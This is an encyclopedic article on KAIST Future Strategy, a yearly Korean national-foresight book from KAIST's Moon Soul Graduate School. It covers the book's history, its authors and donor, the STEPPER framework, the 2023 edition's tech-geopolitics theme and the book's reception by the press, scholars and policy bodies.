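# KAIST Future Strategy: the annual foresight book of KAIST's Moon Soul Graduate School

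## What is KAIST Future Strategy, and who writes and publishes it?

*KAIST Future Strategy* (카이스트 미래전략) is a yearly Korean-language book that describes the major changes its writers expect in South Korea and proposes how the country should respond. It comes from the Moon Soul Graduate School of Future Strategy at KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology), the country's leading science and technology university. The first volumes, beginning with the 2015 edition, were titled *Korean National Future Strategy*.

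Commercial publishers publish the book, so anyone can buy it, though advice on national strategy is most directly useful to people in or near government. The 2023 edition had 632 pages and cost 25,000 won, a little under 20 US dollars, according to Asia Economy's *[A Sip of Books] 2023 Megatrends, KAIST Future Strategy*, an item in a newspaper column that prints short book extracts for general readers.

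### Foresight in a country with five-year governments

The book is a work of foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. People who do foresight usually compare several possible futures, rather than forecast the most probable one, and ask which a society would want and what would have to change to reach it. Heo and Seo (2018), in *National Foresight in Korea*, use "foresight" and "futures studies" as near-synonyms and add that in Korea both terms have mostly meant planning for national development, which helps to explain why a book about the future has "strategy" in its title. Heo and Seo both worked at the school, so theirs is an insider's history, but it is also the fullest account in English of the school's origins.

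Heo and Seo begin their history in 1968, when Lee Hahn-been, who also served as deputy prime minister, founded a committee on the year 2000 that grew into Korea's first society for futures studies. In 1971 thirty-five experts from universities, government, business and the media produced *Korea in the Year 2000*, an official project based on an idea from the American futurist Herman Kahn. A second period began in 1982, as the government passed some of its planning work to think tanks. The Korea Development Institute, the most influential of the state-owned ones, opened a programme on long-term national strategy in 1985. Heo and Seo date the third period from the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which Korean institutions had failed to foresee and which persuaded many of them that they needed a way to prepare for shocks. In 2001 the American writer Alvin Toffler gave President Kim Dae-jung a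 report recommending a knowledge-based society. The fourth period, which Heo and Seo call a renaissance, began in 2013 with the school's founding.

Official technology foresight developed alongside this work but operates differently. Since the 1990s, state researchers have used the Delphi method to survey experts in two rounds. The experts answer a set of questions, see how the group answered, and then answer again. The researchers use the replies to estimate when each technology will arrive. KISTEP, the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, runs these surveys, which feed into science policy on a five-year cycle. The KAIST book comes from a university and has no such official role in policymaking.

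A Korean president serves a single five-year term, and Heo and Seo count frequent changes of government among the biggest obstacles to long-term strategy. They describe a National Assembly special committee on future strategy, set up in 2001, that had no power to review bills and whose members kept changing. They also describe a futures centre that the Science and Technology Policy Institute, another state-funded think tank, opened in 1998 and closed in 2018. Control of a university does not change with the presidency, which is at least one advantage of producing a yearly book on national strategy there. Heo and Seo put more hope in the National Assembly Futures Institute, which opened in May 2018 as a permanent research body attached to the legislature.

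The school was one of several South Korean futures organizations established around the same time. In 2013 a new administration created a Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, and the Korea Development Institute and the state electronics research institute, ETRI, each opened a futures unit. The state's information society agency did the same in 2014. That year the new ministry also formed a Future Preparation Committee of seventeen private experts to identify future threats and opportunities, and the head of the KAIST school became its chair.

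### The school, its founder and its donor

KAIST obtained government approval for the school in 2012. The school admitted master's students first and doctoral students from 2015. According to Heo and Seo, it was the first academic institution in Korea to offer a degree in futures studies. Kim calls it Korea's first research institution for futures studies in *I will create a Question King Award and a Failure Research Institute*, a newspaper profile of the school's founder. That cannot be right if a Korea Futures Studies Institute already existed in 1995, as Heo and Seo report in their chronology.

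One half of the school's teaching covers the theories and methods of futures studies, which students apply to hard domestic and global problems. The other half covers strategy and policy, with an emphasis on formal tools of analysis that connect a national strategy to the details of carrying it out. The school has also taken in related subjects. The menu on KAIST's *Mission & Vision* page lists master's programmes in science journalism and intellectual property alongside the one in future strategy, as well as a "Sejong Academy", which shares its name with the city where most Korean ministries now have their offices.

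The founder was Lee Kwang-hyung, a computer scientist who had written textbooks on system programming and fuzzy theory and popular books on start-ups, creativity and the future. Kim credits him with leading the creation of KAIST's graduate schools of intellectual property and of science journalism in 2009, and of the future strategy school in 2013. KAIST staff and students knew him as the eccentric professor who watched television upside down and wore a different coloured lace in each shoe. He also chaired the ministry's committee and was a leading figure in the Korea Association for Futures Studies, a learned society founded in 2016 with the school's backing. Its members include researchers, journalists, politicians and business people.

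In March 2021 Lee became president of the whole university, a post he held until the summer of 2026. His successor, Bae Choong-sik, took office on 1 July, according to *'Beyond' 내세운 배충식 KAIST 총장 "혁신 넘어 새로운 기준 만드는 대학으로"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the inauguration. The 2023 edition therefore appeared while the school's founder was running KAIST. This means the book has come from people with good access to ministries and to their own university's leadership, though it does not make Lee the author of the series. Readers may want to bear that access in mind when a chapter recommends more public spending on science.

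The school is named after Chung Moon-soul, an entrepreneur who founded Mirae Industry, a maker of semiconductor equipment. (English-language reports also spell his name Jeong Moon-sul and Jung Moon-sul, and the school's MoonSul.) He gave KAIST a total of 51.5 billion won in two gifts, roughly 37 million US dollars at the 2024 exchange rate. This sum is not the school's endowment or the book's budget. He died in 2024 at the age of 86. Asia Economy's obituary, *The First Domestic 'Individual, Large Donation' Former Mirae Industry Chairman Jeong Moon-sul*, ties the gifts to his promise not to pass on his wealth, and includes a photograph of him signing a donation agreement in 2014, when the school was already open. A second Asia Economy obituary, *No Succession of Wealth*, lists the chairmanship of KAIST among his former posts.

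The school's research arm is the Future Strategy Research Center, which KAIST also set up in 2013. (Heo and Seo translate its name as the Research Center for Future Strategy.) The Center has had two regular publications. One was a quarterly magazine, *See Futures*, meant to help people who study the future exchange information and share recent research. The list that accompanies KAIST's *See Futures SUMMER 2017 (No. 15)* (2017) has fifteen issues, from winter 2013 to summer 2017, each downloaded between about 1,300 and 3,000 times. The other is an annual report titled *National Future Strategy*.

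### Two titles and two publishers

That annual report is almost certainly the book sold in shops. Heo and Seo date the Center's periodicals from 2014, when the first volume of *Korean National Future Strategy* came out, and the titles match apart from the word "Korean". Similar evidence links the early volumes to the later ones. They all come from the same school, appear annually, and offer strategy for the nation under a title that ends in "Future Strategy" and an edition year. The edition year is normally one year after the year of publication, so the 2015 edition appeared in 2014.

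| Edition | Title | Published | Named author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Korean National Future Strategy* | 2014 | The school | Icon, Paju |
| 2016 | *Korean National Future Strategy* | 2015 | The school | Icon, Paju |
| 2017 | *Korean National Future Strategy* | 2016 | The school | Icon, Paju |
| 2023 | *KAIST Future Strategy* | 2022, by the usual dating | The school's Future Strategy Research Center | Gimm-Young |

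Icon's (이콘) address is in Paju, a city north-west of Seoul where many Korean publishers have their offices. Gimm-Young (김영사, also written Kim Young-sa) had already published a book by Lee on start-ups in 2000. It is unclear whether this influenced the move.

The title and the publisher both changed between the 2017 and 2023 editions, though not necessarily at the same time. An October 2018 article by Heo and Seo still calls the annual report *National Future Strategy*, which is weak evidence that the title changed around then or later. It is weak because the old name remained in use after the change: the school's website menu still lists a "National Future Strategy Report". The new title shifts the emphasis from the nation to the university and makes the book easier to mistake for a plan for KAIST's own development.

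It is unclear whether editions followed for 2024 and later, but the gap is not evidence that the series has stopped. In May 2026, KISTEP and KAIST held a joint forum on national strategy for 2050. Seo Yongseok, a professor at the school and co-author of the history above, chaired the panel discussion, according to Asia Economy's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*. The speakers came from other institutions, including Seoul National University and the Science and Technology Policy Institute, and discussed AI, a shrinking population, the climate crisis and declining social trust. The forum shows that the school still brings outside specialists together to discuss national strategy, but not whether a new volume has been published or planned.

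### Whose view does a chapter give?

All four editions in the table list an institution as the author. The first three list the school, and the 2023 edition lists the Center. Since the Center is part of the school, the change may reflect only a decision to credit the unit that did the work.

Asia Economy reports that "industry experts" gather every year to forecast megatrends, the large, slow changes that affect many fields at once, and to present strategies for them. If so, at least some of the writing or thinking comes from outside the university. This is plausible because the 2023 volume has chapters on gene editing, next-generation batteries and the blurring of boundaries between industries, which is more than the staff of one graduate school of policy could easily cover alone. But the phrase "industry experts" comes from a short newspaper notice and could mean company engineers, academics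 who work on those industries, or both. It is unclear how many people contribute, how the Center picks them, how much it edits their drafts, and whether it has a standing editorial committee.

The Center has also held public discussions on the book's subject. On Friday 7 February 2014, some months after it was founded, the Center hosted a forum on planning for 2025 with the Korean Federation of Science and Technology Societies at the Press Center in central Seoul. *Forum dedicated to creative ideas begins* (2014), a news report from the following Monday, gives most prominence to Lee O-young, a former culture minister and adviser to the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, who spoke about what a creative economy would need. The Center was thus collecting views on national strategy from well-known outsiders at about the time it must have been planning the first volume, which came out that same year. The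 report does not mention a book or drafts, so it does not establish that the forum was part of the volume's preparation.

Anyone quoting the series may not be able to tell who made a particular claim. For example, Asia Economy reprints a claim from the 2023 edition that the market for rechargeable batteries may grow more than eightfold in ten years, but gives only the chapter's title and not its writer. The prediction might come from an engineer at a battery company with an interest in the answer, a market research firm whose figure the chapter repeats, or a professor at the school who made the estimate independently, and these sources would deserve different amounts of trust. A list of contributors in the book would help if it matched names to chapters. Without such a list, it is accurate to cite the claim as published by the Center, but not to suggest that the Center's staff calculated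 it.

The name on the cover also doesn't commit everyone at the school to what the book says. Heo and Seo, for example, signed an article that the school reissued as a working paper "for discussion and comment", which leaves responsibility for it with the two of them. They fault Korean foresight for relying on government and small groups of experts, a criticism that could also apply to a yearly book in which experts advise the nation. The school therefore has room for more than one opinion about how to study the future, and a chapter of *KAIST Future Strategy* is weak evidence of what its professors collectively believe. It is even weaker evidence of KAIST's position as a university, and the Korean government is not among the book's named authors.

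## How is a volume organised, and what does it argue?

The 2023 edition of *KAIST Future Strategy* takes tech-geopolitics as its theme for the year, the idea that technology decides which states lead in international politics. It also uses a standing list of seven headings: society, technology, environment, population, politics, economy and resources, whose initials spell STEPPER.

### The seven headings

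Lee Kwang-hyung explained the list to a business audience in May 2021, two months after he became president of KAIST. He was speaking at the online breakfast meeting that the Korea International Trade Association holds every month for chief executives. Kim Heung-soon, in *Uncertain Future, Predict with 'Seutepeo'*, reports that Lee called the seven headings the key drivers of the future. ("Seutepeo" is the Korean spelling of STEPPER, turned back into Roman letters.)

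Lee split the future into seven headings because he thought people who try to look at everything at once get only a vague idea of it. He argued that taking one heading at a time lets them make concrete predictions, which a company can use to set definite goals and act on them. Researchers could test this by giving the list to one group of forecasters and a blank page to another, then comparing their accuracy some years later, but Kim doesn't mention any such comparison.

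Lee gave examples for two of the headings. Under technology, a forecaster asks how a technology will develop and when Korean companies plan to adopt it. Under resources, the forecaster asks what will be available and how well companies will be able to use it. The other five headings have roughly their everyday meanings. Society covers how people live together, including their values, education and health. Environment covers climate, pollution and the natural world. Population covers how many people there are, how old they are and where they live. Politics covers government, law and relations between states, and economy covers production, trade, jobs and incomes.

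Lee also told the executives that the two most important of the seven were "human" and "technology", because a company survives in the long run by understanding its market and its own staff and by predicting technical change. "Human" isn't one of the headings, but it seems to span society and population, and the part about markets belongs at least partly to economy. Lee was advising exporters, and a ministry responsible for energy or pensions might reasonably choose a different pair.

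Lee himself had a different emphasis in *Origin of the Future*, his 2024 history of the universe and humanity. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in Librairie Coréenne's bookshop listing (2024), natural conditions drove history's great turning points, and human choices were responses to them. The two positions are compatible if which factor matters more depends on the time horizon. An exporter planning ten years ahead can treat much of the natural world as fixed, but a historian covering several thousand years cannot. *Origin of the Future* ends with an appendix on humanity's future, organised under the STEPPER headings.

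### Where the list came from

STEPPER may have grown out of Lee's work on creativity. He published a book on "three-dimensional creativity" in 2012. In a short review article, *Three Dimensional Creativity*, Lee (2013) proposed that people can train themselves to have new ideas by habitually asking three kinds of question that take them out of present reality. The article's keywords include time, space and field, which are probably the three dimensions. Someone looking at a telephone, for example, might ask what it will be like in thirty years, what it would be like in another country, and what a doctor or a farmer would do with it.

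STEPPER would fit this scheme as a list of fields to try along the third dimension. By early 2016, student research at KAIST on public acceptance of new forms of transport was combining STEPPER with "three-dimensional" forecasting. It is unclear when Lee or a colleague first wrote down the seven headings, or whether they started from an older list.

### STEEP, STEEPLE and KISTEP's megatrends

STEPPER has the same five headings as an older list, STEEP, plus population and resources. Foresight practitioners widely use STEEP, which stands for social, technological, economic, environmental and political factors. *The Futures of Digital Democracy*, which applies it to four imagined societies, credits it to Francis Aguilar, an American business scholar.

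STEEP usually places population and resources under other headings. *The Futures of Digital Democracy* puts demographic shifts under socio-cultural factors, and *Investigation of the Role of Political Participation in Health*, a review of medical and social research, puts access to resources under economic ones. Separate headings make both subjects harder to overlook. The change makes sense for South Korea, which has one of the world's lowest birth rates and imports most of its energy.

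Other people have extended STEEP differently. *Let's Talk Futures* (2025), a literature review of how human-computer interaction researchers write about the future, describes STEEPLE, which adds legal and ethical factors. STEPPER also has seven headings, but none for law or ethics, so a team using it has to remember to raise law under politics and ethics under society.

For its May 2026 forum with KAIST, KISTEP instead drew five megatrends for the period to 2050 from the first year of its seventh foresight survey, Asia Economy reported.

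| STEPPER heading | Place in STEEP | Closest KISTEP megatrend |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Social | Social change and more diverse values |
| Technology | Technological | AI, digital transformation and technological innovation |
| Environment | Environmental | The climate crisis and sustainability |
| Population | Usually within social | Demographic change and a shrinking society |
| Politics | Political | Uncertainty in the global order |
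| Economy | Economic | No separate megatrend |
| Resources | Sometimes within economic | No separate megatrend |

KISTEP may well discuss the economy and resources within its five megatrends. The more important difference is that its megatrends are claims, whereas STEPPER's headings are topics, such as "population". KISTEP's "a shrinking society" could turn out to be wrong if births or immigration rose enough. A reader can therefore check KISTEP's list against events, but can check a STEPPER volume only through the predictions under its headings.

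### What a checklist does and doesn't do

The main benefit of a fixed list is coverage. *Bringing the Nature Futures Framework to life*, a project that produced six stories about desirable futures for nature, used STEEP as the starting point for 22 themes, such as trade, agriculture, law and energy. The participants then filled in a table with a column for each story and a row for each theme, so that every story covered every theme and readers could compare the stories. Similarly, if a yearly book keeps the same headings, readers can compare the population predictions in two editions.

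The questions below illustrate how STEPPER works, using the battery chapter of the 2023 edition as an example. The chapter's writers may have asked others.

- Society: will residents accept electric cars charging beneath their apartment blocks, given the risk of fire?
- Technology: which battery chemistry comes next, and when will factories be able to make it cheaply?
- Environment: do the emissions that electric cars avoid outweigh the pollution from mining and from discarded cells?
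- Population: how many cars will an ageing country buy, and who will work in its factories?
- Politics: which governments will subsidise their own battery makers or restrict exports?
- Economy: can Korean manufacturers stay profitable as prices fall, and what happens to companies that make engine parts?
- Resources: where will the lithium and nickel come from, and how much can recycling supply?

Someone who began with only the technology question would probably have missed several of these. But the list doesn't show how the answers affect one another. If a country with large lithium reserves limited its exports, the price of lithium would rise and manufacturers would invest more in sodium batteries. If those succeeded, the export limit would matter much less. This sequence involves politics, economy, technology and resources, and seven separate chapters could each describe one part of it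 without anyone noticing the whole.

A checklist also gives no probabilities, and seven separate forecasts would not be enough to calculate the chance of a combined outcome. In an invented example, an export limit within ten years and a cheap sodium battery might each have a 30 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9 per cent. If an export limit is what would push companies to make sodium batteries work, the chance of both could be as high as 30 per cent.

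The list also doesn't rank its topics. Scenario planning, which Pierre Wack pioneered at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, includes a separate step for ranking. *Advancing a responsible future quantum internet* (2025) follows a version of his method in which participants collect the factors that might influence a topic, rank them by impact and uncertainty, and build extreme scenarios around two key uncertainties. STEPPER helps only with the collecting. In the battery example, population would probably rank low on uncertainty, because most of the adults of 2035 are already alive. Lithium supply and new chemistry would rank high on both impact and uncertainty. Two extremes for each would give four scenarios, and a Korean manufacturer would most want to prepare for the one in which lithium is scarce and nothing has replaced it.

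### Tech-geopolitics in the 2023 edition

The yearly theme of the 2023 edition gave priority to technology, which the writers treated as the deciding factor in international politics. *2023 Megatrends, KAIST Future Strategy*, a short notice in The Asia Business Daily (Asia Economy's English edition), describes three main parts of the argument. First, the writers describe the current state of a contest for technological dominance led by the United States and China. They then pick seven "game changer" technologies, including advanced biotechnology, 6G (the next generation of mobile networks) and AI semiconductors. Finally, they propose a 100-year strategy for South Korea to become a leading nation in technology. The notice names only three of the seven technologies, but rechargeable batteries have their own chapter and may be a fourth.

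The chapter on advanced biotechnology links a technology to national power most explicitly. It argues that states can use food as a weapon, and that this danger has grown as climate change, industrial building on farmland, population growth and war have put pressure on supplies. Farmers therefore urgently need crops that can withstand a changing climate. Gene editing (making precise changes to an organism's DNA) and synthetic biology can help produce them, so a country that is good at both will be harder to threaten.

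This argument connects at least five of the STEPPER headings, which the list alone can't do. It is reasonable but incomplete, particularly for a country like South Korea that imports most of its grain. Hardier crops would protect South Korea only if friendly exporters or its own farmers, who have limited land, could grow enough of them. The technology could weaken food as a weapon, but it could also strengthen it, because a country that controlled the best edited seeds could use them to put pressure on others.

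Another chapter covers the "Big Blur", the rapid disappearance of boundaries between online and offline, between products and services, and between industries. Its examples are IT companies that enter finance and retailers that move into media. South Korea has well-known cases of both. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, launched a bank in 2017, and the online retailer Coupang started a video service in 2020. This makes policy difficult because governments tend to regulate banks, shops and broadcasters separately, so a company that is two of these at once can be covered by neither regulator or by both.

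The battery chapter introduces a similar phrase, the "Battery of Things", modelled on the "Internet of Things". Its writers observe that most electronic devices are becoming portable and so need rechargeable batteries. According to the chapter's title, the next generation of these batteries should be affordable, long-lasting and lightweight.

The theme is hard to dispute if it means only that leadership in chips or biotechnology gives a state more influence. A stronger version holds that technology now determines who leads. *The 2026 International Order Through Techno-Politics*, a column in the Asia Business Daily, comes close to this, arguing that geographic location and other traditional factors can no longer explain the core of the international system. But the 2023 edition's own subjects suggest that geography still matters, though technology changes how much. Farmland and climate are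 central to the edition's case for gene editing, and batteries need minerals that only some countries have in quantity.

There also seems to be disagreement within the school. Seo Yongseok, the professor who co-wrote the history of Korean foresight, titled a newspaper column *It's Not Technological Supremacy, Stupid*. The title is thin evidence of his reasoning, but it suggests he may not see technological leadership as the main goal of national strategy.

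The 100-year strategy is the most ambitious part of the volume and the hardest to assess. Nobody can predict which technologies will matter in a century, just as a strategist in 1922 could not have planned for semiconductors. A plan of that length is therefore useful mainly for things that stay valuable whatever happens, such as good schools and steady funding for basic research. It is unclear how many of the edition's proposals fit that description.

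### Will the battery market grow eightfold?

The battery chapter in the 2023 edition forecasts that the market will grow more than eightfold in ten years. This is the easiest claim in the edition to test because it includes a number and a date. Eightfold growth over that period would require the market to grow by about 23 per cent a year.

If the ten years began in 2022, they end in 2032, so it is too early to say whether the forecast was right. Steady growth at the forecast rate would put the market at about 1.9 times its 2022 size in 2025 and about 2.3 times in 2026. Official figures well below those levels would make the forecast look doubtful but would not refute it, since growth could speed up later.

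The comparison depends on what "market" means. Battery sales can be measured in money or in the energy the batteries store, and the two diverge when prices fall. If manufacturers sold eight times as much storage at half the price, their revenue would grow only fourfold, so the forecast would be right by one measure and badly wrong by the other. The Asia Business Daily's extract gives neither a unit nor a starting figure, and it doesn't separate car batteries from the rest.

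### The other editions, and AI

The themes of the other editions are harder to establish. The shared title of the 2015, 2016 and 2017 volumes indicates their purpose but not their arguments. At least one earlier volume probably used the same STEPPER headings with different entries beneath them, since the Asia Business Daily describes the keywords in the 2023 edition as "upgraded". It is unclear whether earlier writers gave technology the same priority.

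The same uncertainty applies to AI. The 2023 edition includes AI semiconductors, the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, among its game changers. This suits the theme, because one state can make chips and deny them to another. The other 600 or so pages may also cover jobs, regulation or the dangers of AI itself, which a notice of a few paragraphs could easily skip. The edition's date matters more, because if it came out in 2022, as the usual dating suggests, its writers had almost certainly finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. That would make it a poor guide to what the same people would write about AI now. It is unclear what any edition for 2024 or later says about AI.

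Lee's *Origin of the Future* gives a better idea of how the school's founder has thought about AI since then, though it is not part of the series. Its contents page, as reproduced by Librairie Coréenne, lists AI as "a new intelligence that will change history", alongside stem cells, genetic technology and the merging of humans with computers. Later sections cover the future of work and the AI era as both crisis and opportunity. In an extract from the final chapter, Lee calls for a "Humanism 2.0" that would accept "new humans" as equal members of society, but writes that people must not let "other beings who perform functional roles such as labor" take the initiative. He seems to mean robots and AI systems. If so, he is arguing that humans should stay in control of them, which is a much broader concern than national competition in chipmaking.

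## How have the press, scholars and policy bodies received it?

One newspaper has announced a volume of the series, and two academics have listed three volumes among their references. It is unclear whether any critic has reviewed a volume at length or any ministry has acted on one. Korean newspapers and library bodies may have published reviews, bestseller lists or recommendations that don't appear in English-language coverage. Most of the available evidence is about the people behind the book, who have good access to policymakers, rather than how readers responded to its arguments.

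### An announcement in the press

Asia Economy announced the 2023 edition but didn't review it. The item, in the column "A Sip of Books", contains a paragraph of description, three extracts, and the publisher, page count and price. It doesn't test any of the writers' claims, compare the book with others on the subject or say whether it is worth buying, as a review normally would. Its only judgement is that the book offers "broad and deep insights never seen before", which reads like a publisher's advertisement and comes with no supporting reasons.

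The column treats other books similarly. Its instalment on an investment guide, Asia Business Daily's *[A Sip of Books] Strategic Insights to Overcome the Era of Austerity*, includes a passage that presents semiconductors as the opening battle in a technology war between the United States and China. Other Korean authors were therefore also selling the KAIST volume's theme to general readers. An appearance in the column means an editor thought the extracts would interest people, which is a much weaker endorsement than a good review.

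It is unclear how many copies any edition sold. The series has had two commercial publishers, and such publishers don't usually persist with a book that loses money, so it may have had a steady readership. But universities sometimes buy copies of their own books in bulk, which can keep a series going with few ordinary buyers.

The Center's free magazine has public view and download counts. KAIST's *See Futures SUMMER 2017* (2017) had 4,656 views, compared with 1,823 for the previous autumn's issue. These counts don't show how many people read the magazine. The winter 2016 issue has more downloads (2,951) than views (2,362), so some visitors must have downloaded it more than once or without opening its page. The magazine's readers may also differ from the people who buy the book.

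### Citations by scholars

*Entrepreneur in Academic Research* (Seol and Suh, 2016) lists the 2015, 2016 and 2017 volumes among its references. Neither author worked at KAIST. Seol taught at Hannam University and edited the journal that published the article, and Suh taught at Hoseo University. But Suh had known Lee Kwang-hyung since graduate school in France, and the article is an admiring interview with Lee about his career. It mentions the book only in passing, as the result of a conference the school held every Friday, and doesn't discuss the book's arguments. The citation is good evidence that the three volumes exist, but it doesn't show that other researchers found them useful.

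According to the interview, when Lee proposed the school, some KAIST professors questioned why a science and engineering university should teach a subject that belonged to the humanities and social sciences. Lee answered that technology had become a key factor in futures studies, which gave such a university an advantage. Both sides had a point, since engineers are well placed to judge when a new battery will be ready but not whether a shrinking population will trust its government. The same disagreement could arise over the book.

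Scholars at the school have also referred to the series or its methods. Heo and Seo mention the annual report once in their history of Korean foresight, listing it as one of the Center's publications without assessing it. KAIST students used the STEPPER headings in research on transport. Neither is strong evidence of the book's standing elsewhere, because people tend to know and use their own institution's work. Better evidence would be an outside researcher who relied on one of the book's forecasts or checked it several years later.

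### Access to policymakers

It is also unclear whether any ministry, party or National Assembly committee has cited a volume or adopted one of its proposals. Officials don't always name the books they have read, so a volume could have influenced policy without being cited. Good evidence of influence would need to be specific, such as an unusual proposal that appeared first in the book and later in a law or budget.

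The record does show that the school has access to policy bodies. For example, it held a forum with KISTEP in southern Seoul on 21 May 2026. According to the programme that Asia Economy published beforehand, Shin Dongpyeong, who directs KISTEP's foresight centre, would open with results from the agency's own survey. Five specialists would then propose strategies, including Yoon Junghyun of the Institute for National Security Strategy on security and Park Yongjin of the bond-pricing company KIS Pricing on adapting to the climate crisis. Seo Yongseok's panel would discuss subjects including how ministries could coordinate their policies.

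The announcement doesn't mention the book. The forum started from an official survey and all its presenters came from outside the school, so any ideas that passed between the two institutions may well have gone from KISTEP to KAIST. The event is evidence that a state agency considers the school a suitable partner, but to show the book's influence, KISTEP or a ministry would have to have taken up a proposal from one of its volumes.

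The National Assembly's science committee hosted a lecture by Lee, the school's founder, at the Assembly's library in September 2024. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, said she had invited him after reading his book, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Eccentric President's Proposal*. The book was probably *Origin of the Future*, which came out that year, rather than a volume of the annual series. The newspaper doesn't give a title, and nothing in its account suggests it was the annual series. Lee's lecture covered AI, stem cells and gene editing, and described history as an interaction between humans and their environment, all of which are subjects of *Origin of the Future*.

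The lecture also bears on an apparent match between the series and government policy. By then the government had chosen three "game changer" technologies: AI semiconductors, advanced biotechnology and quantum technology. The 2023 edition, published about two years earlier, had used the same label for a list of seven that included AI semiconductors and advanced biotechnology. But "game changer" is a common phrase, and many governments and companies were interested in both fields, so the two lists could easily have arisen separately. Lee himself proposed a different three. He kept AI semiconductors, narrowed biotechnology to stem cells and gene editing, and replaced quantum technology with climate and energy technology, because quantum "requires a 100-year outlook". (The 2023 edition had offered a strategy for exactly that length of time.)

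Lee also asked for a change in the law that governs KAIST, which he said focused on technology for industrial development. Cha Ji-ho, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed an amendment that would add research on national future strategy to the university's founding purposes. It is unclear whether the Assembly passed it. The amendment would strengthen the school's position and might make the book easier to fund, but it would not require the government to use the book.

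The school can also reach officials through teaching. Seol and Suh report that it ran an Advanced National Future Strategy Program twice a year in Sejong. If civil servants attended, as the location among the ministries suggests, the course may have spread the book's ideas more effectively than bookshop sales did. This influence is hard to trace, because an official who learned to use the STEPPER headings in class would have no reason to cite the book.

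### Foresight as a planning tool

Two papers by people who work in Korean foresight criticise the field as a whole. Parts of both apply to the KAIST series, though neither reviews it.

Besides objecting to the frequent changes of government, Heo and Seo argue that each administration wants achievements of its own, so it uses foresight to plan for goals it has already chosen. They add that national foresight has neglected the public by leaving the agenda to officials and experts. *Vision 2030*, which the finance ministry published in 2006, gave welfare equal weight with growth, a real change for South Korea. Critics immediately objected that the government had done too little to build public agreement for it.

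As a remedy, Heo and Seo recommend participatory foresight, in which citizens help describe and choose futures. Researchers would first offer people several different futures and help them work out what part they might play in each. The government would then collect the futures that communities preferred and connect them to policy. Local foresight units would support this work, with the National Assembly Futures Institute as a hub. Heo and Seo warn that the process will remain superficial if citizens have too few options, their choices have no link to policy, or they never see change in their lives.

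The series is a fairly good counterexample to the complaint about changing governments. The school published the first three volumes under President Park Geun-hye and, by the usual dating, the 2023 edition under Yoon Suk-yeol, two presidents later. The ministry that Park created in 2013, by contrast, had dropped "Future Planning" from its name by the end of 2017. The school's work also did not depend entirely on the government's yearly budget. According to Seol and Suh, 21.5 billion won of Chung Moon-soul's donations went exclusively to creating the school and to research on the future.

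This independence has limits, because KAIST is a state-supported university. Seol and Suh describe how its administrators rejected Lee's plan for a department of biosystems in the early 2000s. Lee took the plan to the science minister, who persuaded KAIST's president to accept it. There is no evidence that a minister has interfered with the book, but ministers evidently could influence the university. The Center's public events could also follow the politics of the day. At the February 2014 forum, Lee O-young spoke about the "creative economy", the Park government's main economic slogan (*Forum dedicated to creative ideas begins*).

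Independence does not guarantee a different kind of foresight either. Heo and Seo describe a presidential commission, launched in 1989, that tried to minimize interference from the sitting government. It produced several scenarios and a preferred vision for 2020, but evaluators judged its work a mere extension of the old five-year economic plans. The 2023 edition could be criticized in the same way because its 100-year strategy starts from the goal of making South Korea a leading nation in technology, a development plan's goal on a longer timetable. To meet Heo and Seo's standard, a volume would also have to describe futures in which Koreans wanted something else, and it is unclear whether any edition does.

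The Friday conference is the best evidence of participation in the book's making. The school had held it about 90 times in roughly two years by the end of 2016, giving many people a chance to comment on ideas before they reached print. But it is unclear whether the conference was open to anyone or only to invited specialists, and whether attendees' comments changed the text. The May 2026 forum was less promising because all eleven people named on its programme were researchers, specialists or company executives, and none was there to represent the public.

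### Elite-led, and hard to carry out

*Comparison on technology foresight studies by Korea government* (Yoo and Ahn, 2017) comes closer to the KAIST series. It examines seven reports from three projects by the science ministry and its predecessors, but leaves out KISTEP's regular foresight surveys, which Yoo and Ahn considered too narrow.

Yoo and Ahn, who both worked at KISTEP, compared the reports using a five-generation scale that the innovation researchers Andersen and Andersen published in 2014. In first-generation foresight, experts try to predict scientific advances and pick winners. The second generation brings in universities and industry, and the third adds government and social groups. The fourth extends the work to regions. In the fifth, many organisations do foresight as part of their own decisions and pay more attention to social problems. A single project can have features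 of both earlier and later generations.

| Project | Published | Who took part | Generation by participants | Generation by aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Korea in the Year 2000* | 1971 | 1,060 people, through surveys and other work | First | Second |
| *Science and Technology Future Vision 2040* | 2010 | Expert committees and 1,111 surveyed scientists and engineers | First | Second |
| *Korea in Ten Years* (five books) | 2015–2017 | Expert panels, with surveys of experts and the public | First | Fifth |

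The aims changed a great deal in 46 years, but Yoo and Ahn found that experts remained in charge throughout. They describe a habit of "enlightening" the public, in which an elite writes the strategy and then delivers it to everyone else. They think this worked when South Korea was poor but is no longer useful.

The KAIST school was a joint partner in producing *Korea in Ten Years*, with Lee chairing the ministry's committee and KISTEP managing the work. Like the KAIST series, the project was published for general readers, in five books, whereas earlier ministry reports had come out as single government documents. Yoo and Ahn accept that this improved communication with the public and that the surveys reached more people than before, but they conclude that the project remained expert-centred and promotional. Selling a book in shops is therefore not enough to answer the charge of elitism, and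 the KAIST series would need evidence that readers or citizens had shaped its contents. The Friday conference might provide that evidence if it was open to them.

Yoo and Ahn's other finding, that recent reports have had less practical effect than older ones, has weaker support. They compare the reports' aims, methods and participants, but don't count how many recommendations any ministry carried out. They infer the decline mainly from the weakening of state-led development, which they believe has left official strategies further removed from the circumstances of companies and researchers. This is plausible, and KISTEP's staff were in a good position to notice it, since their agency had managed the two most recent projects.

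Yoo and Ahn propose tying foresight to public spending. They point to the preliminary feasibility study, in which the finance authorities estimate the long-term effects of a large research programme before funding it. Ahn had already written several papers on this procedure. A university book can't use this approach directly, because the school controls no ministry's budget. By their standard, the series starts from a weaker position than the reports they criticise, which had a ministry's backing.

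The two proposed remedies could also conflict. The school would satisfy Yoo and Ahn by writing proposals detailed enough for budget officials to evaluate, which would probably require more specialists and a narrower range of topics. Satisfying Heo and Seo would mean giving citizens several futures to choose from and waiting for their answer before proposing anything. The school could do one after the other, but it could hardly do both in a single book every year. All four authors agree that foresight needs a link to policy, and KISTEP was still looking for one in 2026. Its acting president, Hwang Jiho, said when announcing the May forum that outlooks on the future should "go beyond simple predictions" and connect to national strategy.
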